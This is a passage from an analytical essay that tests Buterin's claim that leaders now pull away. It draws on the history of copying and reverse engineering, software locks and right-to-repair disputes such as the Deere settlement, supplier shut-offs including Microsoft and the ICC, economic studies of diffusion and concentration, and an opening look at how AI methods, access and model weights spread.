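The costs of size could change the result most, because they can make e negative. Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why one big firm doesn't carry out all production. *Managerial Diseconomies of Scale* (Canbäck, 1997) surveys the answers. Coase pointed to the costs of planning inside a firm and of planners' mistakes. Kenneth Arrow emphasised the cost of handling information. Oliver Williamson listed four problems of large firms: employees in specialised jobs feel less committed, managers become insulated from the people they answer to, pay is harder to tie to results, and messages get distorted as they pass through the hierarchy.

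Canbäck concludes from the literature that these problems hurt a large firm's growth, which e describes, more than its profits. With e at −0.2 and g at 3 per cent, a leader twice the follower's size grows at only 2.6 per cent. The gap closes even if d is zero and the follower never copies anything.

The value of e probably also changes with size. Canbäck describes studies in which a firm's unit costs fall at first, stay roughly level over a wide range of sizes, and rise only when the firm is very large, if they rise at all. If growth follows a similar pattern, a leader could pass the tipping point, pull away for a while and then stall when it became too big to manage.

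Nobody knows where that point is, and it may move. Suppose that each layer of management passes on 90 per cent of what matters in a message. After ten layers, only 35 per cent is left. If software raised the figure to 98 per cent per layer, 82 per cent would get through. A firm of five people has no such layers and would gain nothing from this, so automation might help large organisations more than small ones. Buterin's July post omits this argument. Software would do less about Williamson's other problems, such as managers who have stopped listening to their staff, since they can ignore an accurate message as easily as a garbled one.

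## How products came to be usable without being open to change

Toyota copied a Chevrolet engine, which fits Buterin's premise that selling a product used to open it to copying. But many older technologies spread in other ways, and some barely spread even though their makers sold them widely.

### A spinning mill and a personal computer

In the 1780s Britain had the world's best cotton-spinning machinery. Parliament had banned the export of textile machines and forbidden the workers who understood them to emigrate. Samuel Slater had apprenticed in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Richard Arkwright, the developer of the water-powered spinning frame. In 1789 Slater sailed to New York without telling anyone what he did for a living. By the usual account he took no drawings.

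In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown already owned spinning machines that local mechanics had built in imitation of Arkwright's, but he could not get them to work well enough to use. Slater had the skill to rebuild them with the help of local craftsmen, and by the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power in Pawtucket. Diffusion eroded Britain's lead here even though Britain refused to sell its machines.

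The IBM personal computer fits Buterin's account much better. IBM designed it in about a year and launched it in 1981, using mostly parts that anyone could buy. Microsoft kept the right to sell the operating system to other manufacturers. The main part that only IBM had was the BIOS, a small program stored on a chip that starts the machine and lets other software reach the keyboard, disks and screen. IBM printed the BIOS code in a technical manual, so anyone could read it, but copyright law prevented them from reusing it.

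Copyright covers how a program is written but not what it does. Compaq, a new company in Texas, therefore used two groups of engineers to reproduce what IBM's program did. One group studied IBM's code and described what each function had to do. The other group, which had never seen the code, wrote a new program from the description alone. This method, which engineers call clean-room design, let Compaq show that nobody had copied any lines that happened to resemble IBM's.

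Compaq announced its computer in November 1982. Phoenix Technologies then produced its own clean-room BIOS and sold it to any manufacturer from 1984, so later entrants did not need to reverse-engineer anything. In 1987 IBM tried to regain control with a new range of computers whose patented internal connections rivals would have to license. Nine rivals designed an alternative together, and the industry did not follow IBM.

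IBM had made copying unusually easy by using other companies' parts. Apple had not, and in 1983 it won an appeal against Franklin Computer, which had copied Apple's programs outright. So even in the same industry and period, how far selling a product exposed it to copying depended on the design, the law and how careful the copier was.

### What a seller can withhold now

A modern tractor contains many small computers, called controllers, that run the engine, hydraulics and steering. Programmers write the controllers' software as source code, which other programmers can read. Another program then translates the source code into numerical instructions for the chip, dropping most of the names and comments that explained what each part was for. If the maker delivers only the translation, the software is hard to understand and therefore hard to change. Tools called decompilers can recover something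 close to readable code, and the US National Security Agency has offered one for free since 2019, but the work still takes a lot of skill and time.

A seller that runs the program on its own computers, as with hosted AI models, blocks inspection, change and continued use all at once.

Cryptographic signatures let a maker sell a product and still decide what software runs on it. The maker keeps a secret number, called the private key, and builds a matching public key into the device. It uses the private key to compute a signature for each version of the software, and the device checks that signature before running the software. If the owner alters a single instruction, the check fails, and she can't compute a new signature without the private key. She may therefore understand the software perfectly and still be unable to change it. Makers restrict parts in a similar way. A replacement controller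 may not work until it has been registered with the rest of the machine using an approved software tool, a step called pairing.

If a product is connected to a network, its maker can also alter or disable it after the sale. An update may fix a fault, but it may also close a gap that owners had used to install their own software. A shut-off command can stop the product from running at all. In 2022 Russian forces took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, in Ukraine, and moved some of it as far as Chechnya, where the thieves found that it had been locked remotely. Few people outside Russia objected, but the same mechanism could disable a machine whose owner had paid for it.

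Other barriers are purely legal. The buyer of a tractor owns the hardware but usually has only a licence to use the software, and the licence may forbid reverse engineering. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a US appeals court enforced such a term against a company that had reverse-engineered a rival's program. A licence can prohibit changes that people are technically able to make, but it binds only those who agreed to it.

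Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998, forbids people to get around a technical lock on a copyrighted work, or to make or sell tools for doing so. Software is copyrighted, so the law can cover the lock on a tractor's controller. The Library of Congress reviews exemptions every three years, and in 2015 it granted one that lets owners of vehicles, including tractors, break such locks for repair and lawful modification. These exemptions don't cover making or selling tools, so a company that sold a farmer a tool for breaking her tractor's lock would risk breaking the law, even if she could legally break the lock herself. Section 1201 therefore blocks change mainly for people who lack the skill to do it on their own. Congress also made an exception for people who write compatible programs, which might have protected Compaq's engineers even if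 IBM had locked its code.

### Deere's tractors

Farmers have fought the American manufacturer Deere & Company over several of these barriers. According to the FTC, the US competition regulator, Deere makes the only software tools that can perform every electronic repair on its machines, and it used to give them only to authorised dealers. A farmer could identify and replace a failed part and still have to wait for a dealer to enable the new part through software.

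The FTC and five states sued Deere in 2025, accusing it of monopolising repair. Deere called the case baseless. *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026) reports Deere's argument that it could not monopolise repair services because it does not directly provide them. The two sides settled on 8 July 2026, with Deere neither admitting nor denying the allegations. They sent the agreement to the judge for approval, and Deere promised to comply in the meantime.

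The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) lists 27 functions that Deere must offer on fair and reasonable terms to owners and independent repairers for ten years. They include clearing fault codes, resetting electronic locks during a repair, replacing engines and reinstalling the software on controllers. Deere has until the end of 2026 to make some of these functions available, such as reprogramming a machine offline. It must also share new repair tools once more than half of its American dealer locations have them.

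These functions give farmers much more control over repair than over design. The standard throughout is a machine that works as it did when it left the factory. A farmer can put Deere's software on a new controller, but the order gives her neither the source code nor a way to install her own version, and Deere keeps its intellectual property. The first function listed checks the user's credentials, so she still has to go through Deere's login. Deere doesn't have full control either, because another manufacturer, unnamed in the public version, supplies some of the engines and must give its approval before Deere can open certain functions on them.

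404 Media reports that under Deere's earlier voluntary agreements, the tools were often unavailable, overpriced or worse than what dealers had, and farmers had few ways to enforce the terms. A court can enforce this order, but it is less certain whether farmers will use it. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Wired article in which Deere says its repair service had about a thousand daily users a year after launch. The article suggests that many customers haven't heard of it. Others may prefer to pay a mechanic, which doesn't mean they lack control.

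The dispute is less informative about rival manufacturers, who are the followers in Buterin's argument. A competitor can still buy a Deere tractor, take the gearbox apart and measure every gear. The software locks make it harder to learn from the controllers, but they mainly protected the dealers' repair business.

### A court and its email

The International Criminal Court (ICC) used Microsoft's software for its office work. In February 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. According to ICC staff cited in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025), Microsoft cancelled Khan's email address and he moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

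Microsoft disputes this account. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that the sanctioned official's access to its services had ended, after months of contact with the court, but denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the ICC itself. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In February 2026, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward went further and told British MPs that the ICC, not Microsoft, had decided to cut Khan off. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company later asked for the record to be changed.

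Khan lost his account after the sanctions, but it is unclear who decided to close it. The answer matters more for judging Microsoft's conduct than for judging the court's control over its email. Even if the ICC closed the account, it did so because its supplier was subject to American law. A court that ran its own email would not have had to discuss the matter with Microsoft.

In another case, the supplier's power is clear. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that Microsoft had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry during its review of allegations in The Guardian about an Israeli military unit. Smith wrote that Microsoft, like every company, decides what products and services to offer. Welcoming that decision means accepting that a supplier had the power to make it, even against part of a state with a strong army.

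Microsoft has tried to reassure its European customers. Fortune quotes Smith's pledge that the company would fight any government order to suspend its European cloud operations, in court if necessary. Microsoft might lose that fight. Milward also told the MPs about a version of Microsoft's cloud that can handle certain kinds of work while disconnected for a period.

In October 2025 the ICC decided to leave Microsoft for openDesk, a German package of open-source office software, according to the University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025). Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reports that the court had switched by September 2026, and had paid its staff months in advance in case sanctions disrupted the payroll. On 9 October the United States extended its sanctions to the whole court. American companies,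 including technology companies, got six months to end their business with it, according to Quell's *'Piece by piece': Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (2026).

The court gained control of its office software without access to Microsoft's source code. Many programmers know how to write a word processor or an email server, and some of them publish their code, so the diffusion of ideas produced a substitute for Microsoft's closed products. But the sanctions also cut the court off from US dollars and American financial services, which software cannot replace.

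### Buses, inverters and trains

Remote access now extends to imported machines that cities depend on. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, took two electric buses inside a mountain, away from outside signals, to test what their makers could do to them. It found that the Chinese company Yutong could reach the battery and power controls of its bus over the mobile network to install updates and diagnose faults, and so could in theory stop the bus. The other bus, from the Dutch company VDL, did not accept updates this way. Ruter reported no case of Yutong stopping a bus. Ruter also found it fairly easy to disconnect the bus from the network, so an owner willing to give up remote updates can take back this part of control.

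In November 2024, solar inverters made by Deye, a Chinese company, stopped working in the United States and several other countries and displayed a message that they were not approved for use there. These devices convert current from solar panels for household use. Owners lost the use of inverters they had paid for because of a commercial dispute between Deye and Sol-Ark, an American company that sold Deye's products.

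In Poland, some trains built by Newag would not start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. SPS hired a group of hackers called Dragon Sector, who reverse-engineered the control software and got the trains running again. In 2023 the hackers reported finding instructions that disabled a train if it stood too long at the coordinates of competitors' workshops. Newag denies adding these instructions and has sued both Dragon Sector and SPS. Reverse engineering can still defeat a lock, but the victim may need a workshop with money at stake, rare skills and a willingness to go to court.

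### Sealed products before software

American telephone users in 1960 had less control over their phones than most smartphone owners have today. AT&T, which ran the Bell System as a near-monopoly, leased telephones to customers and forbade them to attach anything it had not supplied. It even tried to ban the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing, but an appeals court ruled against the ban in 1956.

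Thomas Carter, a Texan businessman, sold the Carterfone, a device that connected two-way radios to the telephone network. The user placed an ordinary telephone handset in its cradle, and sound passed between the handset and the device without a wire. In its Carterfone decision of 1968, the Federal Communications Commission struck down AT&T's ban on such attachments. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from it before connecting their own equipment. Technical standards replaced this requirement several years later.

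During the same period, Bell shared its ideas widely. In 1952 it taught companies that had paid a $25,000 licence fee how to make transistors, and under a 1956 antitrust settlement it opened its existing patents to American firms without charge. Its customers' telephones, however, stayed closed to change. This combination of shared ideas and closed products is at least 70 years old, although Buterin presents it as a modern development.

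The genetics of hybrid maize keep farmers from copying it, so it needs no electronic lock. A seed company makes the hybrid by crossing two inbred lines. At every gene where the parents differ, the offspring carry one version from each, and this mixture makes the plants vigorous and uniform. If farmers save seed from them, only about half of the next generation carries both versions of any given one of these genes. The crop is uneven and yields less, so farmers buy new seed every year. They can inspect the seed as closely as they like, but they can't reproduce it without the parent lines, which the company keeps.

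Hybrids went from almost none of the maize planted by American farmers in the early 1930s to nearly all of it by the late 1950s. Yet no single company came to control American agriculture, partly because public universities and research stations released parent lines that any seed company could use. Many competitors may be able to make a product even when its users cannot change it.

Some older technical secrets lasted longer than most software does. Europeans bought Chinese porcelain for centuries before experimenters in Saxony worked out how to make it, in about 1708. They could learn little about the clay or the kiln temperature from a finished cup. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in England, kept their obstetric forceps secret for about a century by attending births themselves and hiding the instrument. Their patients benefited from the forceps without seeing them, much as customers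 of a hosted service use software they never see.

### How much of "lower than before" survives

People have more control over much software than the buyer of any machine had over it in 1935. Anyone can download the free operating system Linux, and since 2017 the world's 500 fastest supercomputers have all run it. Toyoda's engineers could study the Chevrolet engine, but they had to redraw it and cast every copy in metal.

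Courts have also protected some reverse engineering. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a US appeals court let a company take apart a game console's code to make compatible games. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), another US appeals court refused to let a printer maker use section 1201 to keep out a rival's chips for toner cartridges. European Union law allows people to decompile a program for compatibility, within limits, even if the licence forbids it. Repair laws and the Deere order have reopened some products that their makers had closed.

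The table compares the two periods step by step.

| Step | Before software was common | Now | Likely change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding a product | Buyers could study an engine, but learned little from porcelain | Anyone can read free software, but nobody outside can read a hosted program | No clear direction |
| Changing it | Owners could alter most machines they had bought, though not leased phones | Signatures and section 1201 can stop even an owner | Harder for many products with software in them |
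| Keeping it running | Suppliers could withhold parts or end a lease | Suppliers can also disable a product they have sold | Harder for connected products |
| Building a rival product | Followers needed skill, materials and often a factory | They still do, but many can start from free software | Easier in much of software, unclear elsewhere |

Buterin's claim is strongest for keeping a product running, because remote shut-off is new. It is also fairly strong for changing a product, since makers now put signed software into things that used to be purely mechanical. It is weakest for building a rival product, the step that does most to help followers catch up with a leader. The histories of Slater's spinning frames and Saxon porcelain suggest that followers often learned from experienced people and from their own experiments, which locked software does not prevent.

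Suppliers have therefore gained power over their customers more clearly than they have extended their lead over competitors. A country could have engineers as good as any abroad and still be vulnerable to a foreign company because its buses, inverters and government offices run on that company's software. This power can become concentrated even if the supplier's technical lead doesn't widen, and a country that catches up in research will not escape it until it also replaces the products it bought.

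## Evidence on whether ideas spread faster and catching up has slowed

To find out whether followers now catch up more slowly than they used to, economists have compared countries over two centuries and firms over the last few decades. Individual histories, such as those of Slater's mill and Deere's tractors, can't establish this. Some of the economists' findings also bear on control, though none of them set out to measure it.

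### Technologies arrive sooner, but poorer countries use less of them

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the cotton-spinning spindles of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983. For each country, they estimated the adoption lag, which is roughly the time between a technology's invention and its arrival there. They also estimated the intensity of use, which is how much of the technology the country goes on to use, after allowing for the size of its economy.

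They separated late arrival from lower use by looking at curves of use over time. The number of telephones in a country, for example, grows quickly at first and more steadily later. If the telephone arrives 20 years late, the whole curve moves 20 years to the right. If people use fewer telephones, the curve moves down. The method assumes that the curve bends the same way everywhere, and the data were consistent with that in 94 per cent of cases.

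The table gives averages for some of the technologies. The last column compares the average country with 17 Western ones.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Average intensity of use (West = 100%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
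| Tractors | 1892 | 57 years | 30% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Adoption lags fell fastest outside the West. On Comin and Mestieri's trend lines, a technology from 1820 reached non-Western countries about 42 years later than Western ones. For a technology from 1983, the difference is three or four years. The lags estimated for the newest technologies are probably somewhat too low, because a 50-year delay for something invented in 1983 would not have shown up by 2017.

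However, non-Western countries' intensity of use relative to the West was about 40 per cent lower for each century later that a technology was invented.

Comin and Mestieri then put both trends into a model of economic growth. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, and the model reproduces about three quarters of the increase. In the nineteenth century, lags and intensity each account for about half of the widening. In the twentieth, the shrinking lags alone would have narrowed the gap, but it widened because of intensity. If intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial levels, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

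This looks a lot like Buterin's claim, in that technologies reach everyone sooner while something else holds followers back, but intensity of use is different from control. Intensity is high in a country that imports millions of locked phones, even if nobody there can change the software, and low in a country where a hundred engineers can design a telephone exchange but few people can afford a telephone. The two are related, because people who can repair and adapt machines get more use out of them for the same money, and people who use machines a lot have more chances to learn how they work. Intensity also depends on many other things, including roads, credit, taxes and lobbying by threatened industries.

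The timing also doesn't fit well with sealed products as the explanation. Intensity was already diverging in the nineteenth century, long before anyone could lock a machine with software. In the table, the average country is closer to the West in its use of computers, mobile phones and the internet than in its use of cars and tractors, which owners could take apart. Comin and Mestieri do not know why intensity diverged. They found no pattern of newer technologies needing more capital, and they point out that the quality of institutions has converged over the period.

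### Citations, patents and inventors

An adoption lag also depends on money and permission, so it only roughly measures how fast ideas travel. Patent citations are a closer measure, because a patent cites the earlier patents it builds on. The time before someone cites an invention gives some idea of how quickly others learned of it.

In *Is Distance Dying at Last?* (2011), Griffith, Lee and Van Reenen examined more than two million patent citations made between 1975 and 1999. Inventors cited patents from their own country sooner than foreign ones, but this difference shrank over the period, though less in pharmaceuticals and information technology. Internet access has since spread to about two thirds of the world's people, who can read a foreign patent the day it appears, even if they may not understand it. This evidence supports Buterin's view that ideas "probably" spread faster now.

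American data on firms suggest the opposite. Akcigit, Ates and Chikis (2023), in *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape*, report that since the early 2000s a growing share of the citations in American patents has gone to earlier patents of the same firm, which they read as one of several signs that less knowledge passes between firms. The increase could also be a side effect of patent ownership becoming more concentrated. A firm that owned 10 per cent of the relevant patents and cited at random would cite itself 10 per cent of the time. If it came to own 20 per cent, its share of self-citations would double without any change in how ideas spread.

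Patents have become more concentrated. *Slowing Business Dynamism and Productivity Growth in the United States* (Akcigit and Ates, 2020) reports that the 1 per cent of patenting firms with the most patents registered about 35 per cent of new patents in the early 1980s and almost 50 per cent three decades later. Their share of the patents that changed hands rose from 30 to 55 per cent. The share of new patents going to firms that had never patented before fell by more than half in 25 years.

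However, a patent applicant has to publish a description of the invention, and in return can forbid others to use it until the patent expires. Large firms' growing patent collections are therefore better evidence about who may use ideas than about how far ideas have spread. A small firm may know exactly how a rival's product works and still fear being sued for making something similar.

Inventors have also become more concentrated, with a growing share working for firms that are more than 20 years old and have more than 1,000 employees. Akcigit and Ates found that when inventors move to large established firms, their wages rise but they invent less, and their inventions are of lower quality. If large firms hire inventors partly to keep them away from competitors, they weaken one of the ways ideas can still spread when products are sealed.

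### The best firms and the rest

*The Best versus the Rest* (2016), by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compares the most productive 5 per cent of firms with all the others. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, productivity has grown since 2002 by about 3 per cent a year at the leading firms and by less than 1 per cent at the rest. At those rates, the leaders' advantage grows by more than a fifth in ten years.

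The most productive 5 per cent are not the same firms every year, so the figures do not track a fixed set of leaders pulling away. The database also covers American firms poorly. Economists usually measure productivity in money, so a firm that only raises its prices can look more productive. But when the OECD team corrected for markups (how far prices exceed costs), it found an even stronger slowdown in catching up.

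Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues (2024), in *Last but Not Least*, studied the least productive 40 per cent of firms in each industry, using data from 1995 to 2014 for 13 countries, not including the United States. They compared these laggards with the most productive 10 per cent of firms in the same country and industry, and estimated how much faster laggards grew when they were further behind.

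In less digital industries, a laggard with a 10 per cent larger productivity gap grew about 2.2 percentage points faster the following year. In digital-intensive industries, which invest heavily in computers and software, employ many IT specialists or sell a lot online, it grew about 1.6 points faster. The difference between the two groups was larger for a measure of productivity that also counts machines and buildings, at 1.7 points in less digital industries and 0.9 in digital-intensive ones. Laggards also caught up more slowly in industries that employ more highly skilled workers. In an additional test, catching up slowed over the whole period.

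The equation behind these estimates has the same form as the catching-up term d × ln R in the two-actor model. It gives a d of about 22 per cent in less digital industries and 16 per cent in digital ones, far above the 2 and 4 per cent in the earlier illustrations. But most laggards are small, many are young firms that soon improve or close, and the study measures growth only among those that survive. A country or a large company trying to overtake the world leader is in a very different position.

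Berlingieri and colleagues think that laggards in digital industries lack the absorptive capacity they need. The drag on catching up in these industries was worse in countries where many workers had too much or too little education for their jobs, and where banks charged small firms much higher interest than large ones. It was weaker where governments paid for more of firms' research. These findings concern skill and money, and they suggest that many laggards would struggle even if every product on the market were open to inspection.

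The results for purchased IT services bear more directly on renting technology. If sealing products were the main obstacle to catching up, laggards should do especially badly in industries that buy many of these services, which include data processing, consulting and software on one-year licences. Laggards did catch up more slowly in these industries, but the effect was only about a third as strong as in industries that invest heavily in software and databases. This does not support Buterin's argument, though it is a weak test because the category is much broader than hosted software.

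### A model that blames weaker diffusion

*What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (Akcigit and Ates, 2019) makes the strongest claim for the importance of diffusion. It tries to explain ten trends in the American economy since about 1980. These include large firms gaining market share, profits rising as a share of national income, fewer new firms entering, workers changing jobs less often because fewer firms are expanding or shrinking, and markups growing. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that the average American markup rose from 21 per cent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 per cent. The median did not change, so the increase came from firms that already had high markups. Some economists dispute the increase because it depends on whether selling and administrative expenses count as part of the cost.

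In Akcigit and Ates's model, two firms compete in each industry. Sometimes they are level, and sometimes one leads. A simplified version from 2020 shows how diffusion affects concentration. Let x be the yearly rate at which each of two level firms pulls ahead through invention, y the rate at which a follower draws level through its own inventions, and δ the rate at which it draws level by learning from the leader. In the long run, as many industries must become unequal as become level again, so the share of industries with a leader is

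2x / (2x + y + δ)

If x is 5 per cent, y is 4 per cent and δ is 6 per cent, half of all industries have a leader. If δ falls to 1 per cent and the other rates stay the same, two thirds do. In the full model, firms also respond to the fall in δ. Followers that are far behind invest less because they have little hope of catching up, new firms have less reason to enter, and leaders make less effort because no rival is close behind them.

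Akcigit and Ates matched their full model to the economy of 1980 and then tested four possible causes of the later trends: lower corporate taxes, higher research subsidies, higher costs of starting a firm, and weaker knowledge diffusion. In the 2019 draft, weaker diffusion accounts for at least half of every trend and more than 70 per cent of most, while the other causes rarely account for more than 10 per cent. The abstract of the published version, *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (2023), contains no percentages but still describes weaker diffusion as having the "dominant role".

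They also tested lower interest rates, declining research productivity, and weaker bargaining power for workers as explanations. Only weaker diffusion moved nine of the trends in the direction observed at once. Declining research productivity, for instance, reduced concentration in the model, whereas actual concentration rose.

The model is hard to apply to Buterin's argument because its "knowledge diffusion" covers more than the spread of ideas. Akcigit and Ates describe the rate of diffusion, δ, as standing for any mechanism by which followers learn from leaders. They suggest that heavier use of patents, or customer data that only one firm has, might lower it. Sealed products, badly trained engineers or ideas that travel more slowly would lower it too. Because the model cannot separate the spread of ideas from the ability to use them, δ could have fallen even if ideas spread faster throughout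 the period.

Akcigit and Ates also use the model to compare only a limited set of possible causes, and they acknowledge that each trend may have others. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2023) propose one in *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents*. In their theory, either running many product lines has become cheaper or the efficiency advantage of large firms has grown, so the most efficient firms expand into new markets. This expansion increases concentration and speeds up growth for a while before growth slows, even if diffusion does not weaken. If they are right, Buterin's premises about the advantages and disadvantages of size would explain the rise of large firms without his premise about sealed products.

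### Software that firms keep for themselves

The closest thing to evidence about control is Bessen's *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* (2023), which measures how often one of the four largest firms in an industry drops out of the top four. Across the economy, this now happens about half as often as in 2000. Among banks, the chance of dropping out within four years fell from 14.9 per cent in the 1990s to 10.1 per cent in the 2010s. The four largest banks had 14 per cent of the market in 1997 and have 20 per cent now.

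Bessen blames software that large firms develop for their own use, on which firms spend about $240 billion a year. Walmart's systems, for example, track more than 100,000 items per store and adjust stocks quickly as demand changes. In industries where dominant firms invest more in such software, smaller productive firms grow more slowly and the dominant firms gain market share. This correlation could arise because successful firms can afford more software, but Bessen cites econometric work that he considers plausible evidence of a causal effect.

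Bessen thinks people are still producing new ideas. They start many technology companies and publish plenty of research, but after 2000, firms grew only half as fast as equally productive firms had in the 1980s and 1990s. In the past, he argues, leading firms often licensed their technology, employees left to start competing firms, or other researchers reached the same result independently. He thinks these things now happen more slowly, partly because the systems are too complex to imitate.

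This fits the idea that followers can know roughly what a leader does without being able to do it themselves. But the mechanism differs from Buterin's. A retailer that wants to copy Walmart's logistics has no sealed product to open, because Walmart built the software for its own use. Permission to read the code wouldn't be enough either, since the retailer would also need the data, the warehouses and people who know how to run the system.

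Bessen's suggested remedy raises another problem for a strict focus on control. Amazon turned its internal computing systems into AWS, a service any company can rent. Research he cites finds that cloud services help productive start-ups grow, even though customers can't take Amazon's systems with them and may find it hard to switch suppliers. Renting can evidently help a follower compete with its other rivals while making it dependent on the company it rents from.

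### Large leaders have slowed down too

Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by about 3.5 per cent a year from 1987 to 2007 and hardly at all from 2010 to 2022. In *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* (2026), Lashkari and Pearce found that leaders and followers among large manufacturers slowed down together, both in the industries that had been growing fastest and in the others. They defined leaders as the top 10 per cent of listed firms in each industry by number of employees, and ranking firms by revenue gave the same result. If followers had merely lost the ability to copy, one might expect leaders to have kept growing while everyone else fell behind.

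When they ranked firms by productivity instead, as the OECD team had done, they found that the most productive firms kept growing while the others stagnated. However, these firms were mostly smaller than the firms that ranked highest by employment, and they did not stay at the top for as long. Both studies can be right, because "leader" refers to different firms in each.

Buterin worries about the biggest actors, so the ranking by size is more relevant to him. It gives little sign that size brought faster productivity growth in American manufacturing after 2010. A large firm could still have gained power without becoming more productive, by buying competitors or raising prices. Manufacturing also excludes most software and internet companies, where Buterin's argument should work best.

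The slowdown among leading firms fits Akcigit and Ates's model, which predicts that leaders relax once followers stop threatening them. But Lashkari and Pearce found that research spending had generally risen, which seems at odds with leaders relaxing. They also found that a given increase in research spending produced a smaller gain in productivity than before. They think research has become less productive, as if good ideas were getting harder to find. Akcigit and colleagues might reply that large firms hire more inventors and use them badly, which would also raise spending without producing much.

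If research has become harder, Buterin's premise about faster technical progress is in doubt for manufacturing. In the two-actor model, slower growth at the frontier makes leads easier to close, but the followers in this study did not close them because their own growth also slowed.

### Concentration in a town, a country and a century

Concentration can rise nationally while falling locally. This matters because rising concentration is often the first evidence people cite when they argue that leaders have become harder to catch. Suppose ten equally large towns each have two hardware shops of the same size, all with different owners, so that each owner has 5 per cent of the national market. A chain then opens a shop in every town and takes a third of the sales in each. It now has 33 per cent of the national market, yet customers in each town have three shops to choose from instead of two.

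Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2018) found that concentration rose nationally but fell locally in several American industries. Smith and Ocampo later found, however, that local concentration in retailing had risen too. They used census data on what each shop sold, instead of treating all shops of one type as competitors.

Local competition matters most for prices. It matters less for the kind of power Buterin has in mind, because a chain with a third of the national market can pressure suppliers and politicians even if it has competitors in every town. But the growth of such a chain does not necessarily mean that ideas have failed to spread. The chain may have brought a better way of running shops to places where local owners had never managed to introduce it, while keeping control of the method at head office.

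Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, used American tax statistics to show that the largest 1 per cent of corporations owned about 70 per cent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97 per cent by 2018. Concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. It rose more in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, and the industries where it rose most also tended to grow faster. Kwon and colleagues conclude that economies of scale have become stronger.

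The rise in concentration is good evidence for Buterin's premise about the advantages of size, at least within one country. It is a poor sign that products have become harder to copy, because concentration was already rising when competitors could still take most products apart. It is also weak evidence about the dominance of any single firm, since in a country with a million corporations the largest 1 per cent are 10,000 firms, many of which compete with one another.

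### What nobody has measured

No study has tracked over time how well followers can inspect, modify and keep running a leader's technology. Economists have counted machines and patents, measured market shares, and estimated how quickly productivity gaps close. These measures depend partly on such control, but also on skill, money, demand and the law.

To test Buterin's claim directly, researchers would have to compare similar products from different decades, recording which ones buyers could open and alter, when rivals first understood how each one worked, and how long they took to match it. If a rival took six years to match a product and understood it only after five, the slow spread of ideas caused most of the delay. If it understood the product within a month but still took six years, the researchers would have to find out whether a sealed design, a patent or the lack of a factory held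 it back.

Such records exist for some famous products, like the IBM personal computer that Compaq copied. But people remember that case because the copying worked. A fair sample would also have to include products that nobody managed to copy and those that nobody thought worth copying.

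## Artificial intelligence as a test of the distinction

AI is one of the few technologies with records like these. Developers release models on known dates and testers score them on the same problems, so researchers can count the days between a leader reaching a score and a follower matching it.

Four things in AI have spread at very different rates: the methods for building a model, access to a hosted model, the weights of the trained model, and the chips, electricity and data used to train and run one.

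### A billion users and a dozen developers

Access has spread furthest. OpenAI alone has around a billion users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. There are far fewer developers. The explorer covers five developers of the most capable models: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Adding the makers of the open models that Amazon (2026) compares with its own would bring the number to about a dozen.

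The ratio of AI developers to users is, by itself, weak evidence about control. The car industry also has a few dozen large manufacturers and over a billion drivers. But drivers can take their cars to any mechanic, whereas OpenAI can change or withdraw its models at any time.

Methods have spread unevenly. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said that it had reused the base model of GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training follows a model's very expensive first pass through a huge body of text. Competitors can learn a lot from such an announcement about how to use their own computers.

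Reproducing a model would also require its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases provided the information about its data that the standard definition of open source requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that published its national model's data and training code along with the weights, so this kind of openness is possible but rare.

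### How far behind the open models are

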